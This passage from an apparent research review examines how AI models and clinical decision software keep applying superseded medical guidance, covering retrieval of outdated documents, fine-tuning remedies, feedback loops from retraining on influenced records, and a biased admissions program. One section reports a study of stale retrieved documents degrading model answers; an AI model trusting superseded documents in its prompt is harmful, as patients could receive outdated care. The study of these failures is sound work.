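The common errors were leaving out parts of the guidance, including qualifiers that changed who should get the treatment, and updating only part of the advice. Other answers stated the advice too strongly or too weakly, or applied it to the wrong patients. In the blood-pressure example, a model might correctly recommend a drug at 8.4% risk but leave out the lifestyle changes or the restriction to mildly raised blood pressure.

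Full application is a demanding standard because an answer that misses one part of the recommendation fails. If a recommendation has *k* parts and the model gets each one right independently with probability *p*, the chance of a complete answer is $p^k$. With four parts, Qwen3-4B's full-application rate of 58.5% would correspond to getting about 87% of the parts right, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 77.9% to about 94%. As this predicts, longer recommendations were harder to apply fully, and an increase of one standard deviation in length roughly halved the odds of a complete answer.

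The test may also have made omissions more likely. Its prompt asked for a direct and concise recommendation, and Qwen3-4B ran with its reasoning mode off and could write at most 256 tokens, or somewhat under 200 words.

Outdated advice appeared most often when a guideline had adjusted a recommendation without abandoning it. Qwen3-4B included outdated content in 10.7% of answers about changes in the strength or certainty of advice and in 10.6% of those about treatments that the guideline had extended to more patients. It did so in only 3.0% of answers about additions, as expected when there is little old advice to repeat. After Zeng and colleagues adjusted for length and other differences, the odds of outdated content were still more than four times as high for changes in strength as for additions.

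### A model as grader

GPT-5 extracted the revisions, verified them and graded the answers, so if it misread a revision when extracting it, the error could have carried through to the results. The grader also came from the same company as the GPT-5.6 models, which it scored highest. As a partial check, GPT-5.6 Sol regraded all of Qwen3-4B's answers. It agreed with GPT-5 on full application in 88.5% of cases and found a gap of 31.4 points, compared with GPT-5's 32.3.

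Two physicians, an orthopaedic surgeon and a cardiac surgeon, provided a better check. They independently judged 300 answers without seeing the model's grades, then settled their disagreements. They found that 92.3% of the answers recognised the revision, 79.3% were clinically correct and 52.0% applied the revision fully. GPT-5 was slightly more lenient, grading 57.3% of the same answers as complete. Its grades for completeness matched the physicians' final ones in 85.3% of cases, close to the 88.0% rate at which the physicians had initially agreed with each other. The two surgeons were not experts in every specialty the guidelines covered, but their results make it unlikely that automated grading alone explains the gap.

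Of the 144 answers the physicians considered incomplete, they judged 61 clinically wrong and the other 83 acceptable in what they covered. A hospital choosing a model should therefore give clinical correctness more weight than the headline gap. By that measure, GPT-5.6 Sol got 8.4% of the revisions wrong even with the relevant passages in its prompt.

Doctors leave things out too. In the study by Bergamaschi and colleagues, nine primary care physicians working without AI wrote plans that fully met the reference advice in 50.5% of 200 general scenarios. More than half of those scenarios called for hospital or specialist care, and doctors tend to write short notes, which a grader looking for omissions will mark down. Guidelines are also a limited standard because they change slowly and are too general for many individual patients.

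### When the prompt contains the wrong guideline

Outside a test, someone or something has to choose which document the model uses. Bergamaschi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, measured what happens when that choice is wrong. They used BMJ Best Practice, a continuously updated medical reference with US and international editions. A model compared the December 2025 and September 2026 versions of the US edition, found substantive changes in 140 topics, and wrote 630 patient scenarios whose correct answer depended on a change. Seven Gemini Flash and Flash Lite models then wrote a management plan for each scenario.

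Without a document, an average of 70.9% of plans across the seven models followed the updated advice. Web search raised this by 4.6 percentage points, and supplying the updated article raised it by 15.0. When the researchers supplied the outdated article, the share fell well below the no-document level in every model.

Giving models guidance for the wrong region also sharply lowered their scores, for both regions. For a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a low cardiovascular risk, for example, the US edition recommends a statin and the international edition, following UK guidance, does not. In 731 pairs of scenarios like this one, models given no documents scored 11.1 points higher on the US version than on the international one. Giving them the international edition raised their score on the international version by 18.9 points, to 77.0%.

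Models tend to follow the text in the prompt, which produces both the gains and the losses. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) isolated the harm by counting only questions that a model answered correctly without documents. Outdated documents caused models to get some of these questions wrong even when the prompt did not tell them to trust the documents. The effect was stronger when the prompt explicitly told them to follow the documents.

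Whether retrieval helps therefore depends on how often it finds the current document. Let $a_0$ be the share of good answers without a document, $a_c$ the share with the current one and $a_s$ the share with the superseded one. If a search returns the current document with probability *c* and the superseded one with probability *s*, and otherwise finds nothing useful, it improves the average answer only when

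$$c\,(a_c-a_0) > s\,(a_0-a_s)$$

In the Google study, $a_c-a_0$ was 15 points. If, hypothetically, a superseded document lowered accuracy by 30 points, the search would have to find the current version twice as often as the old one for the gains to offset the losses.

Ordinary search programs are poorly equipped to tell the two apart. Many convert the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, *q* and *d*, and return the passages with the highest cosine similarity:

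$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Plain retrieval finds text by measuring how close it is in meaning to a question. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that if an editor changes "30 days" to "60 days" in a policy, both versions are about equally close to a question about the time limit. The paper cites an earlier system, VersionRAG, that tracks which version replaced which. VersionRAG answered 90% of questions about changing documents correctly, compared with 58% for plain retrieval.

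Document dates help search programs avoid outdated advice, but they are not enough. *Stale-Document Poisoning* found that taking dates into account consistently reduced the harm when the recorded dates were reliable. But a review article published this month may repeat a recommendation that a panel withdrew last year, and a ten-year-old guideline may still be in force, so the search program must also check whether the advice still applies. *SentryLine* (2026), which describes a question-answering system for cancer care, reports that earlier clinical systems treated each guideline as a fixed snapshot and that none of them detected superseded recommendations.

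A search can also miss the right topic. When Gemini 3.8 Flash chose up to five BMJ articles by title for each of 3,200 general scenarios, it included the right one in 97.3% of treatment cases but only 56.1% of cases where the diagnosis was still open.

Even when a model has the right article, the irrelevant sections can mislead it. On the same scenarios, 92.4% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's plans followed the reference advice when the model had the full article, and 96.2% did when it had only the relevant section. In one scenario, a patient had a trapped nerve in the lower back and weakness in the foot, which the guideline says requires an immediate MRI scan. With only the relevant section, the model ordered the scan in most runs. With the full article, it usually postponed or declined the scan, following a rule meant for uncomplicated back pain of less than six weeks.

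Models that run their own searches face both difficulties. When Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5 two sets of search tools, one raised its accuracy on current advice by 5.6 points and the other lowered it by 3.2. In a typical failure, the model found the correct guideline, but a web search added documents that conflicted with it.

### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell a model to prioritize the new evidence. When Zeng and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B, outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3% of answers, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The larger problem was answers that did not fully apply the new evidence. The share that did rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, a change that chance could explain.

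A developer who can change the model's parameters has other options. In preference fine-tuning, each training example pairs a question *x* with a better answer, $y_w$, and a worse one, $y_l$. Wu and colleagues used a method called direct preference optimisation, which minimises

$$L(\theta)=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

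Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the model favours the current advice over the outdated advice more strongly than $p_{\text{ref}}$ does. Ordinary imitation doesn't compare the two, so a model that has learned to endorse the new recommendation may still endorse the old one when asked about it separately.

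Retrieval and fine-tuning worked best together. In Llama-3-8B, retrieval alone raised the conflict ratio from 0.45 to 0.70, probably because the retrieved text resembled the altered advice closely enough to make it seem confirmed. Fine-tuning alone lowered the ratio only to 0.43, but the combination lowered it to 0.26. In Ministral-8B, the combination lowered the ratio from 0.34 to 0.10. The test conditions were favourable, however. The team trained the models until they had memorised all 195 pairs, then tested them on stories built from the same pairs. The retrieval library contained only current advice, so the models were never given a superseded document.

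Huang and colleagues tested whether training on contrasts between current and non-current advice carries over to new cases. They asked Qwen3-4B about current US cancer guidelines, and wherever it rejected a recommendation, they recorded the answer it preferred and the difference between the two. The preferred answer did not have to come from an old guideline. They turned these contrasts into exam questions in four formats. In the most successful format, several patient cases share one pool of possible answers, so the model has to match each piece of advice to the patient it fits.

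In the test, the model had to assign the correct stage to each of 1,992 cases from a US cancer registry. Training on the matching questions raised accuracy from 57.6% to 64.8%. Training on the same material in the other three formats raised it to between 61.5% and 62.7%. Basic retrieval reached 59.6%. Two methods that edit specific facts in a model's parameters reached 63.8% and 57.9%.

The methods differed more in their side effects, which matter because an update that corrects cancer staging could make other medical answers worse. On a separate test based on real conversations with clinicians, the matching questions raised Qwen3-4B's score slightly, from 0.247 to 0.263. Retrieval lowered it to 0.177, and the editing methods to below 0.10.

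| Remedy | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Seven Gemini Flash and Flash Lite models | Plans that follow updated advice | 70.9% | 75.5% |
| Updated article in the prompt | Same models | Same | 70.9% | 85.9% |
| Instruction to prioritise new evidence | Qwen3-4B | Revisions fully applied | 58.5% | 59.3% |
| Retrieval | Llama-3-8B | Conflict ratio (lower is better) | 0.45 | 0.70 |
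| Preference fine-tuning | Llama-3-8B | Same | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Retrieval and fine-tuning | Llama-3-8B | Same | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Retrieval | Qwen3-4B | Correct cancer stage | 57.6% | 59.6% |
| Training on contrasts | Qwen3-4B | Same | 57.6% | 64.8% |

Only rows that use the same measure are directly comparable. Supplying the right article produced the largest gain in percentage points, and web search produced less than a third of that gain. The most useful investment for a hospital may therefore be a library of guidelines, with someone to keep it current and remove superseded editions. Retraining makes more sense for small models, which seem to benefit less from retrieved text.

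### How far the results apply to current models

Of the models tested, GPT-5.6 is the closest to today's most capable models, but its results, from October 2026, cover only revisions that the researchers placed in the prompt. The Google study is a month newer but tested only the smaller and faster Gemini models. Its no-document condition gives the most recent results for answers from memory. OpenAI and Google have both released newer generations of models since these studies. *Facts Fade Fast* and the study by Wu and colleagues used models from 2023 to early 2025, so their error rates probably overstate the problem today.

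None of the fine-tuning results cover a frontier model. Wu and colleagues could fine-tune only three small open models, partly because companies do not release the parameters of their best models. The largest model Huang and colleagues trained had 14 billion parameters. They also tested several frontier models from early 2026 on the cancer-staging cases, without extra training. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 65.6% and GPT-5.4 65.1%. The trained Qwen3-4B, which is far smaller, scored nearly as high at 64.8%.

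Newer models have done better on nearly all of these tests, so the current generation would probably improve on the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody has yet published a test of how current models respond to a superseded guideline, and being better at following documents could make them follow superseded guidelines more often.

The tests also go out of date. Huang and colleagues checked an older set of guideline questions, MedGUIDE, against current US advice. In its liver-cancer section, 92.2% of the questions still agreed with the guideline, and training on the matching questions raised Qwen3-4B's score from 63.1% to 82.1%. In the lung-cancer section, where the guideline changes four to six times a year, only 43.8% still agreed. The same training lowered the score on that section from 32.7% to 23.2%, and every other update method lowered it too. But on lung-cancer cases with current answers,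 the trained model improved from 44.8% to 58.4%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1% on the lung-cancer section, but only 43.8% of the section's expected answers still agree with the guideline. It must therefore have given the expected but outdated answer to at least 41% of the questions. The questions may have been in its training text, or the options may not have included the current advice.

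## How decision support keeps superseded practice in use

Outdated advice in a hospital's ordering software can change what a patient receives. Hospitals store such advice mainly as order sets and alerts, which staff write by hand. An order set is a ready-made list of tests and treatments for one diagnosis or situation, from which a clinician picks what the patient needs. An alert is a message that appears when an order or a record meets some condition. Clinicians often follow order sets and alerts, the resulting orders go into the hospital's records, and an imitation model may later train on those records. If the model's suggestions then appear on the same screen, they change the decisions that become its next training data. This feedback loop can keep a superseded practice going when clinicians would otherwise have dropped it.

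### Who keeps order sets and alerts current

In *Patterns and Perceptions of Standard Order Set Use Among Physicians*, Naicker, Tariq and colleagues (2024) counted 335,066 uses of order sets at five Australian hospitals between January and May 2021, or about 2,200 a day. Clinicians there usually lead the work of writing and revising the sets, and clinical networks and hospital committees approve them.

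Keeping order sets current is a lot of work. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee maintains 1,496 of them, according to Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Optimizing Order Sets With a Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent System*. *Teams, Tools, Processes and Resources to Manage Oncologic Clinical Decision Support* notes that the Institute for Safe Medication Practices recommends a biannual review of order sets. If that means twice a year, Vanderbilt would need to complete about 12 reviews every working day. Hospital staff often rely on outside literature services to learn when guidelines change, which Liu and colleagues say leads to delays and missed updates.

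Their remedy was a group of GPT-4o agents that searched the literature and proposed changes. A physician found at least one useful proposal for 52 of 62 order sets. Some proposals filled gaps unrelated to new evidence, such as adding acetaminophen to a list for chronic back pain, so 52 is not a count of outdated sets. Only 19% of the 639 proposals were useful. At 29 to 58 cents a set, the software could go through all of Vanderbilt's order sets for under $900, but people would have to read about 15,000 proposals.

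Liu and colleagues also compared proposals for nine heavily used order sets with what clinicians had ordered in 2024. They counted a proposed removal as consistent with practice if clinicians rarely ordered the item. The orders came from visits where clinicians had used the same order set, so an obsolete item that they kept ticking because it was listed would have looked worth keeping.

Alerts can fail without anyone editing them. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) collects 68 cases from 14 US sites. One rule reminded doctors to test the thyroid of patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for at least a year. When the drug's internal ID number changed, nobody updated the rule, so the alert stopped appearing for patients who started the drug after that. In another case, a hospital added a new brand of the epilepsy drug carbamazepine to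 its ordering system but not to the rule that prompted blood tests, so doctors whose patients took that brand got no reminder.

The most common causes of the faults were mistakes in building a rule, mistakes in designing it, and new codes or terms that the rule did not cover. Users reported most of the faults. They can easily notice an alert that keeps appearing for the wrong patients but are unlikely to notice one that has stopped appearing, so stopped alerts are probably underrepresented among the 68 cases. Wright and colleagues found some previously unknown faults by plotting how many times each alert appeared per day and looking for sudden jumps or drops.

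*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, an earlier case series and survey, found that nearly all health systems had experienced such malfunctions. Healthcare IT News' *Clinical decision support malfunctions are widespread and persistent, AMIA says* reported that 62% of respondents blamed software upgrades, 62% blamed changed codes or data fields, and 41% said someone had accidentally switched a rule on or off. Each 62% represented 18 people, so the survey had only about 29 respondents.

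Most of these are technical faults, in which the medical advice was still right but the software failed to deliver it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists changed clinical recommendations as a cause, but it is much less clear how many alerts give superseded advice on an average day. Since 2022, US hospitals have had to attest each year that they have conducted a self-assessment of the safety of their record systems, according to *Revisions to the Safety Assurance Factors for Electronic Health Record Resilience*.

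### A kidney equation that outlived its replacement

Laboratories estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood by putting a blood test result, age and sex into an equation. A 2009 version also used race, and gave Black patients an estimate about 16% higher than other patients with the same values. A higher estimate can delay a diagnosis of kidney disease or a place on a transplant list. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* recounts that in 2021 a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt a new equation without race.

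By March 2022, 30% of laboratories had adopted the 2021 race-free equation for estimating glomerular filtration rate, according to *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, which argues against the change. A 2023 survey cited in *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* found that 65.8% had adopted it, so about a third of the surveyed laboratories still had not.

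A doctor in one of those places could follow every current guideline and still act on an estimate from an earlier equation, because the laboratory reports a finished number. The decision then enters the record as an ordinary expert decision. A model trained on that record cannot learn that the doctor would have chosen differently with another equation, unless the record also includes which equation the laboratory used.

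### How readily clinicians follow the screen

Hydroxyethyl starch is a fluid that intensive care doctors once gave widely to support the circulation. An intensive care unit in Bristol, England, included it in the prescribing template for new patients. A major study reported harm in January 2008, and use of the fluid fell but soon rose again. A journal club and talks by senior doctors did not end its use. In April 2009 the unit removed it from the template, though doctors could still find it by searching the prescribing system. The share of patients who received it fell from 54.1% to 3.1%.

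The Bristol unit had no comparison group, but the size and timing of the drop make the template by far the most likely cause. *The Impact of Changes to an Electronic Admission Order Set on Prescribing* (2020) cites this result and similar ones from elsewhere. In one, a hospital removed the tick box for a thyroid test from its critical care order set, and the share of these tests that were inappropriate fell from 60.6% to 20%.

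Defaults work just as well for advice that later turns out to be doubtful. In January 2010 the Bristol unit added chlorhexidine mouthwash to the same template to prevent pneumonia in patients on ventilators, and the share prescribed it rose from 55.3% to 90.4%. *Effect of oral chlorhexidine de-adoption and implementation of an oral care bundle* (2021), which tested withdrawing the mouthwash, reported that hospitals still used it widely even though later studies had linked it to excess deaths. Guidance published in 2022 no longer recommended it. A hospital that had made the mouthwash a default would have had to find and edit every template that contained it.

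Clinicians also readily use suggestions from a model. *OrderRex clinical user testing* (Kumar, Aikens and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in which 43 physicians placed orders for five simulated patients. For each case, physicians were randomly assigned to have access to an order recommender or not, in a ratio of three to two. They used its suggestions in 98% of the cases where it was available.

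For the primary outcome, a panel of clinicians scored how appropriate each order was. The average score was 0.11 lower with the recommender (95% confidence interval: 0.41 lower to 0.20 higher), so the trial showed no clear difference in quality. Physicians with the recommender placed slightly more orders, a median of 16, compared with 15 without it.

The 98% is a share of cases, and a physician can use some suggestions in a case and ignore others. Kumar and colleagues tested the recommender's ordinary suggestions, so their trial does not measure how often physicians would accept a superseded one.

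Clinicians are more resistant to software alerts that an order they have just placed is wrong. In a pilot trial in 2022 and 2023, alerts about the doses of two anticoagulants led clinicians to change the prescription in 34.2% of 243 encounters, according to *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*. Most of the alerts were for apixaban doses that were too low. Much of the difference may arise because a list of suggestions saves a clinician time before she has decided, whereas an alert prompts her to reconsider.

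The more recent evidence on reliance on wrong advice comes from interviews. One doctor told Naicker and colleagues about an order set that defaulted to a local guideline with a lower dosing threshold than the state recommended. Colleagues who did not check the maximum dose could give patients too little. The researchers interviewed only nine doctors and did not check their accounts against records, so this shows that the error can happen but not how often.

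### The loop in numbers

The earlier calculation of how long a retrained model takes to change its recommendation left out the model's own influence. To include it, suppose that every clinician has chosen A for years and that a trial then shows B to be better. A share *a* of clinicians choose whatever the model lists first, and the rest read the trial and choose B at once. The model starts with A at the top, so the new records show B in a share 1 − *a* of cases. If the model is retrained continuously with a data half-life of *h* months, the weighted share of B after *m* months is

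$$(1-a)\left(1-2^{-m/h}\right)$$

The model switches when this passes one half, which happens at

$$m=h\,\log_2\frac{2(1-a)}{1-2a}\qquad\text{if } a<\tfrac12$$

With *a* = 0.3, the fraction is 1.4 / 0.4 = 3.5 and the model switches after about 1.8 half-lives. At the four-month half-life measured for hospital orders, the switch takes a little over seven months, compared with four if nobody follows the model. When *a* is one half or more, B never makes up more than half of the records, so the model never switches. Fresher data would not help, because A would make up at least half of even last month's records.

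A model that suggests actions in proportion to their frequency behaves differently. Let *q* be the weighted share of B in its records. Followers now choose B with probability *q*, so new records contain B in a share (1 − *a*) + *aq* of cases, which is always above *q* until *q* reaches 1. Solving for *q* gives

$$q=1-2^{-(1-a)m/h}$$

Following the model therefore stretches the half-life from *h* to *h* / (1 − *a*) but does not stop the change.

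| Share who follow the model | Time until the top suggestion becomes B | Time until B is half of proportional suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | *h* | *h* |
| 30% | 1.8*h* | 1.4*h* |
| 40% | 2.6*h* | 1.7*h* |
| 50% | never | 2*h* |
| 90% | never | 10*h* |

With proportional suggestions, two patients with the same condition may get different advice by chance. Showing clinicians both probabilities would avoid this, unless they just picked the larger one.

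These results assume a steady number of cases, records that contain only A before the trial, and a fixed share of followers who never hear of the trial. In reality some followers would learn about B, and a model stuck on A would start to move towards B once *a* fell below one half. But the calculation is too optimistic in assuming that all independent clinicians switch immediately. If only a share *r* of them do, B appears in (1 − *a*)*r* of the new records. The model then gets stuck when *a* reaches 37.5% if *r* = 0.8, or about 17% if *r* = 0.6.

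The size of *a* in practice is an open question, but the Bristol figures offer a rough guide. If the whole drop from 54.1% to 3.1% was due to the template, listing the fluid accounted for its use in about half of all patients, which is right at the threshold. But that template was a short list of defaults, and *a* may be smaller for a recommender that shows ten suggestions. Even if it lists A first and B second, a doctor who has read the trial can easily pick B.

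The loop can preserve a good practice as well as a bad one. Once the model switches to B, the people who follow it choose B too, so a worse practice that later became popular would have to account for more than half of all decisions to displace B.

### The lock-in hypothesis

In the example above, followers copy an action without changing their beliefs. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied a loop in which a language model and its users change each other's beliefs. They define lock-in as a belief becoming irreversibly entrenched, and they hypothesize that the loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs.

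Their model has *N* members, one AI adviser and *N* − 1 people, who all try to estimate the same unknown number. At each step everyone takes a new noisy measurement. Each person combines her own measurements with the adviser's latest estimate, and the adviser combines its own with everyone else's. A trust level sets how much weight one member gives to another's stated confidence. A level of 1 means taking that confidence at face value, and 0 means ignoring it. The adviser's trust level for each person is $\lambda_1$, and each person's trust level for the adviser is $\lambda_2$.

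The error comes from counting evidence twice. A person treats the adviser as an independent source, although its estimate already includes what she told it. Let $u_t$ be a person's confidence at step *t*, $v_t$ the adviser's, and $p_t$ the confidence that a member's own measurements justify. Then

$$u_{t+1}=p_{t+1}+\lambda_2 v_t\qquad\qquad v_{t+1}=p_{t+1}+(N-1)\lambda_1 u_t$$

A person's old confidence returns from the adviser multiplied by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this product is above 1, the returned confidence grows exponentially, while the confidence from real measurements grows only in proportion to time. The first few measurements, including their errors, then outweigh all later ones. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then settles on the true value with probability zero, but that everyone reaches it with probability one if the product is 1 or less. In numerical simulations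 with 15 runs per setting, the estimates moved towards the truth when the product was 0.9, and every run ended on a false value when it was 1.1.

If the adviser adds up its users' confidence, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold with 100 users, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If it averages their confidence instead, so that $\lambda_1 = 1/(N-1)$, the product is $\lambda_2$, and lock-in requires people to trust the adviser more than they trust themselves. The paper adds in a footnote that people tend to lower their trust as a group grows. It also notes that fact-checking, and abilities that an AI system gains without learning from people, would have the opposite effect.

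The team then replaced the equations with language models. They assigned opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum to 100 agents, each a copy of GPT-4.1-Nano. Each agent repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that could read and summarise everyone's opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence from outside. The simulations therefore show that opinions can converge by being passed around, but they did not test whether a surprising trial result would have broken the consensus.

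Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion. If newer models carry users' ideas back to them, variety should fall faster when the site switches to a newer version. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could test.

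Other measures were less consistent. Most of the alternative measures showed no clear effect for the last of the three switches, to a version of GPT-3.5. Over the whole period, variety in these value-laden concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the team followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed towards a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant.

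The researchers call this early-stage evidence and are not certain why the drops occurred. Another change around the same dates could have caused them. Less variety in what people type also doesn't show that they share a false belief, and none of this data is about medical decisions. The theorem is more useful here because it identifies the condition that people treat a model's advice as independent of what they and their colleagues already believed. A doctor makes that mistake if she sees a recommender's ranking as confirmation of her own habit when the ranking is a count of her department's habits.

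### Models retrained on records they have changed

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulated the retraining step with real patient records. Its models predict outcomes such as death and kidney injury rather than imitating expert decisions, but as with imitation models, using them alters their training data.

Suppose a model predicts that a patient is likely to die, staff act on the prediction and the patient lives. The record now links dangerous test results with survival, so a model later trained on it will underestimate how dangerous those results are. Vaid and colleagues divided intensive care records from a Boston hospital into ten periods. They trained a model to predict death on one period, then simulated its use in the next by changing some recorded deaths to survivals. They retrained the model on the altered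 records and repeated the process.

In the smallest effect tested, 5% of the model's correct warnings prevented a death. After one retraining, the AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 when warnings had no effect. With the alarm set to catch 90% of deaths, 73% of survivors would have triggered a false alarm instead of 56% (a specificity of 0.27 instead of 0.44). Performance was fairly stable after the first one or two retrainings.

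Successful warnings may explain only part of the decline. The simulation also assumed that staff neglected 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly marked as safe, and that these neglected patients had the bad outcome. In a group of 1,000 patients of whom 100 would die, successful warnings at the 5% rate would change four or five records from death to survival, and neglect would change about four from survival to death.

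Using one model can also distort the data used to train another. In a second simulation, with New York records, staff used a model that predicted kidney injury, which often precedes death. A second model was then trained on the resulting records to predict death. When half of the correct kidney warnings worked, 185 of the 1,074 deaths in the training data became survivals, and the second model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. A developer who checked only for earlier use of a death-prediction model at that hospital would have missed the problem.

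The two kinds of loop shift measured accuracy in opposite directions. A model that predicts outcomes appears less accurate when it is used well, because the patients it warned about survive. An imitation model appears more accurate as clinicians follow it, because their decisions match its suggestions more often. A hospital that watched only for falling accuracy would investigate the outcome model but have no reason to check the imitation model.

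### One update for every user

Central control of advice can also spread a change much faster than persuading doctors one at a time. LabCorp and Quest Diagnostics, whose laboratories account for more than 40% of US test volume, adopted the new kidney equation in February and July 2022, according to *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*. By late October 2022, little more than a year after the recommendation, 70% of recent reports in a large database of patient records used the new equation. At the average pace Balas and Boren estimated for new procedures, reaching 70% would have taken about 22 years.

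An edit can also correct a model that keeps recommending A because its recommendations shape the records it learns from. If a hospital removes A from the screen and lists B first, clinicians who follow the top suggestion choose B too, and all new records show B. Even if every clinician had been following the model, its records would favour B after one half-life, which is about four months for hospital orders. The hospital would have to keep the edit in place until then, because the model would otherwise put A back at the top.

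Updating decision support does not always change practice as intended. *The Impact of Changes to an Electronic Admission Order Set on Prescribing* compared 100 patients before and 100 after three evidence-based changes to an intensive care order set in 2018. Use of a newly added class of stomach-protecting drug rose from 0% to 20% of patients. Doctors never ordered a new schedule for acetaminophen, which was already on the list in another form. The hospital also moved a fluid called lactated Ringer's to the top of its list to encourage its use over saline, but orders for it fell from 17% to 4%. Patients in the second group may have needed less fluid, since saline orders fell too. The hospital had not told the doctors about the changes, which may be why they overlooked the new acetaminophen option.

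A mistaken edit spreads as quickly as a correct one. Changing the ID number for amiodarone removed the thyroid test reminder for every new patient on the drug at once, whereas a doctor who forgets the test affects only her own patients.

### Keeping independent decisions in the record

A hospital can weaken the loop by recording what the software suggested, in what order, and whether the clinician accepted it. A developer could then train the next model only on decisions that clinicians made without following a suggestion. In the worked example, clinicians choose B in all of those decisions after the trial, so the model would switch to B after one half-life, regardless of how many clinicians followed the old advice.

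Real clinicians, however, do not reject advice at random. They may overrule it mainly for unusual patients, so a model trained only on those decisions would learn how to treat exceptions. Recording which warnings staff acted on also does not fully repair a model that predicts outcomes. Vaid and colleagues tried adding this information to the training data and, separately, leaving out patients whose warnings staff had acted on. Both methods mostly restored one measure of accuracy after retraining, but neither restored the lost specificity. In the second simulation, where one model affected another, neither method made a noticeable difference when staff acted successfully on a large share of warnings.

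Withholding the software's suggestions in randomly chosen cases avoids the problem of unusual patients. In the trial by Kumar and colleagues, suggestions were withheld in about two-fifths of cases. Such cases show what clinicians now do without help, although habits picked up from earlier suggestions may still affect their decisions. The trial found no clear loss of quality without the recommender, which makes withholding it easier to justify, at least for that kind of advice.

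The developer needs to analyse the cases without suggestions separately. Suppose a model still recommends A, 60% of clinicians follow it, and the hospital withholds its suggestions in 20% of cases. If the model trains on all the records, A still appears in 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the new ones, and the model takes about 4.7 half-lives to switch to B. If it trains only on the cases without suggestions, it switches after one half-life.

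A hospital can detect a large change in practice from a fairly small number of unassisted cases. If 80% of independent clinicians have moved to B, B will be the majority choice in a sample of 20 cases more than 99% of the time. A hospital that withholds suggestions in 5% of cases would need 400 patients to collect those 20, which is feasible for pneumonia. For a diagnosis with 36 admissions a year, collecting them would take about 11 years, so hospitals would have to pool their unassisted cases or ask specialists to review the advice directly.

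## Courts, admissions and programming after the rules changed

A hospital can check its software against the decisions clinicians make without it. That check fails when the clinicians' own decisions break the rules, as happened with staff decisions at a London medical school in the 1980s.

### A screening program at St George's

St George's Hospital Medical School received about 2,000 applications a year for 150 places and interviewed roughly a quarter of applicants. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to choose whom to interview, partly to save work and partly to remove inconsistencies between selectors. *A blot on the profession*, a *British Medical Journal* editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), reports that Franglen analysed how staff made their choices and adjusted the program to match. By 1979 its results correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's grades, and by 1982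 it did all the initial selection.

In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, complained to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that enforced the Race Relations Act. They said the program discriminated against women and people with non-European names. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from ethnic minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or origin. The school later offered places to three people it had turned down.

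British law already prohibited both kinds of discrimination when Franglen finished adjusting the program, but the panel's grades did not reflect that. Because the program was judged by how well it matched those grades, the panel's bias counted as correct. Removing the penalty for a foreign surname would have reduced agreement with the panel and made the program seem less accurate.

The agreement figure was also too coarse to show the problem. Sixty people are equivalent to about 12% of the roughly 500 interviews but only 3% of the 2,000 applicants, so a fair program and an unfair one could have agreed with the panel about equally often.

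Goldberg's formulas outperformed the psychologists they copied because they removed the random error from the psychologists' judgments and kept everything else. At St George's, the same consistency meant that the program applied the penalty to every form, while human readers would probably have varied. Even so, Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias. They worried about what was happening elsewhere because about 12% of St George's students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school.

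A written formula is easier to inspect than a panel's habits because it can be read line by line. At St George's, anyone who read the program could have found the penalty, but *A Blot on the Profession* reports that many of the staff did not know what the program contained, and that those who knew did not report the bias. The Commission recommended that everyone who uses a program to select students should find out what is in it. It also wanted application forms to include a question about racial origin, because without that information nobody could compare acceptance rates between groups.

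### Bail scores from before a reform

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial. Many courts give the judge a risk score based on records of earlier defendants. The score's developers look for facts in those records that were associated with a missed court date or a new arrest, and assign points to each. A defendant under 30 might get three points and an older defendant one. The total puts the defendant in a risk category.

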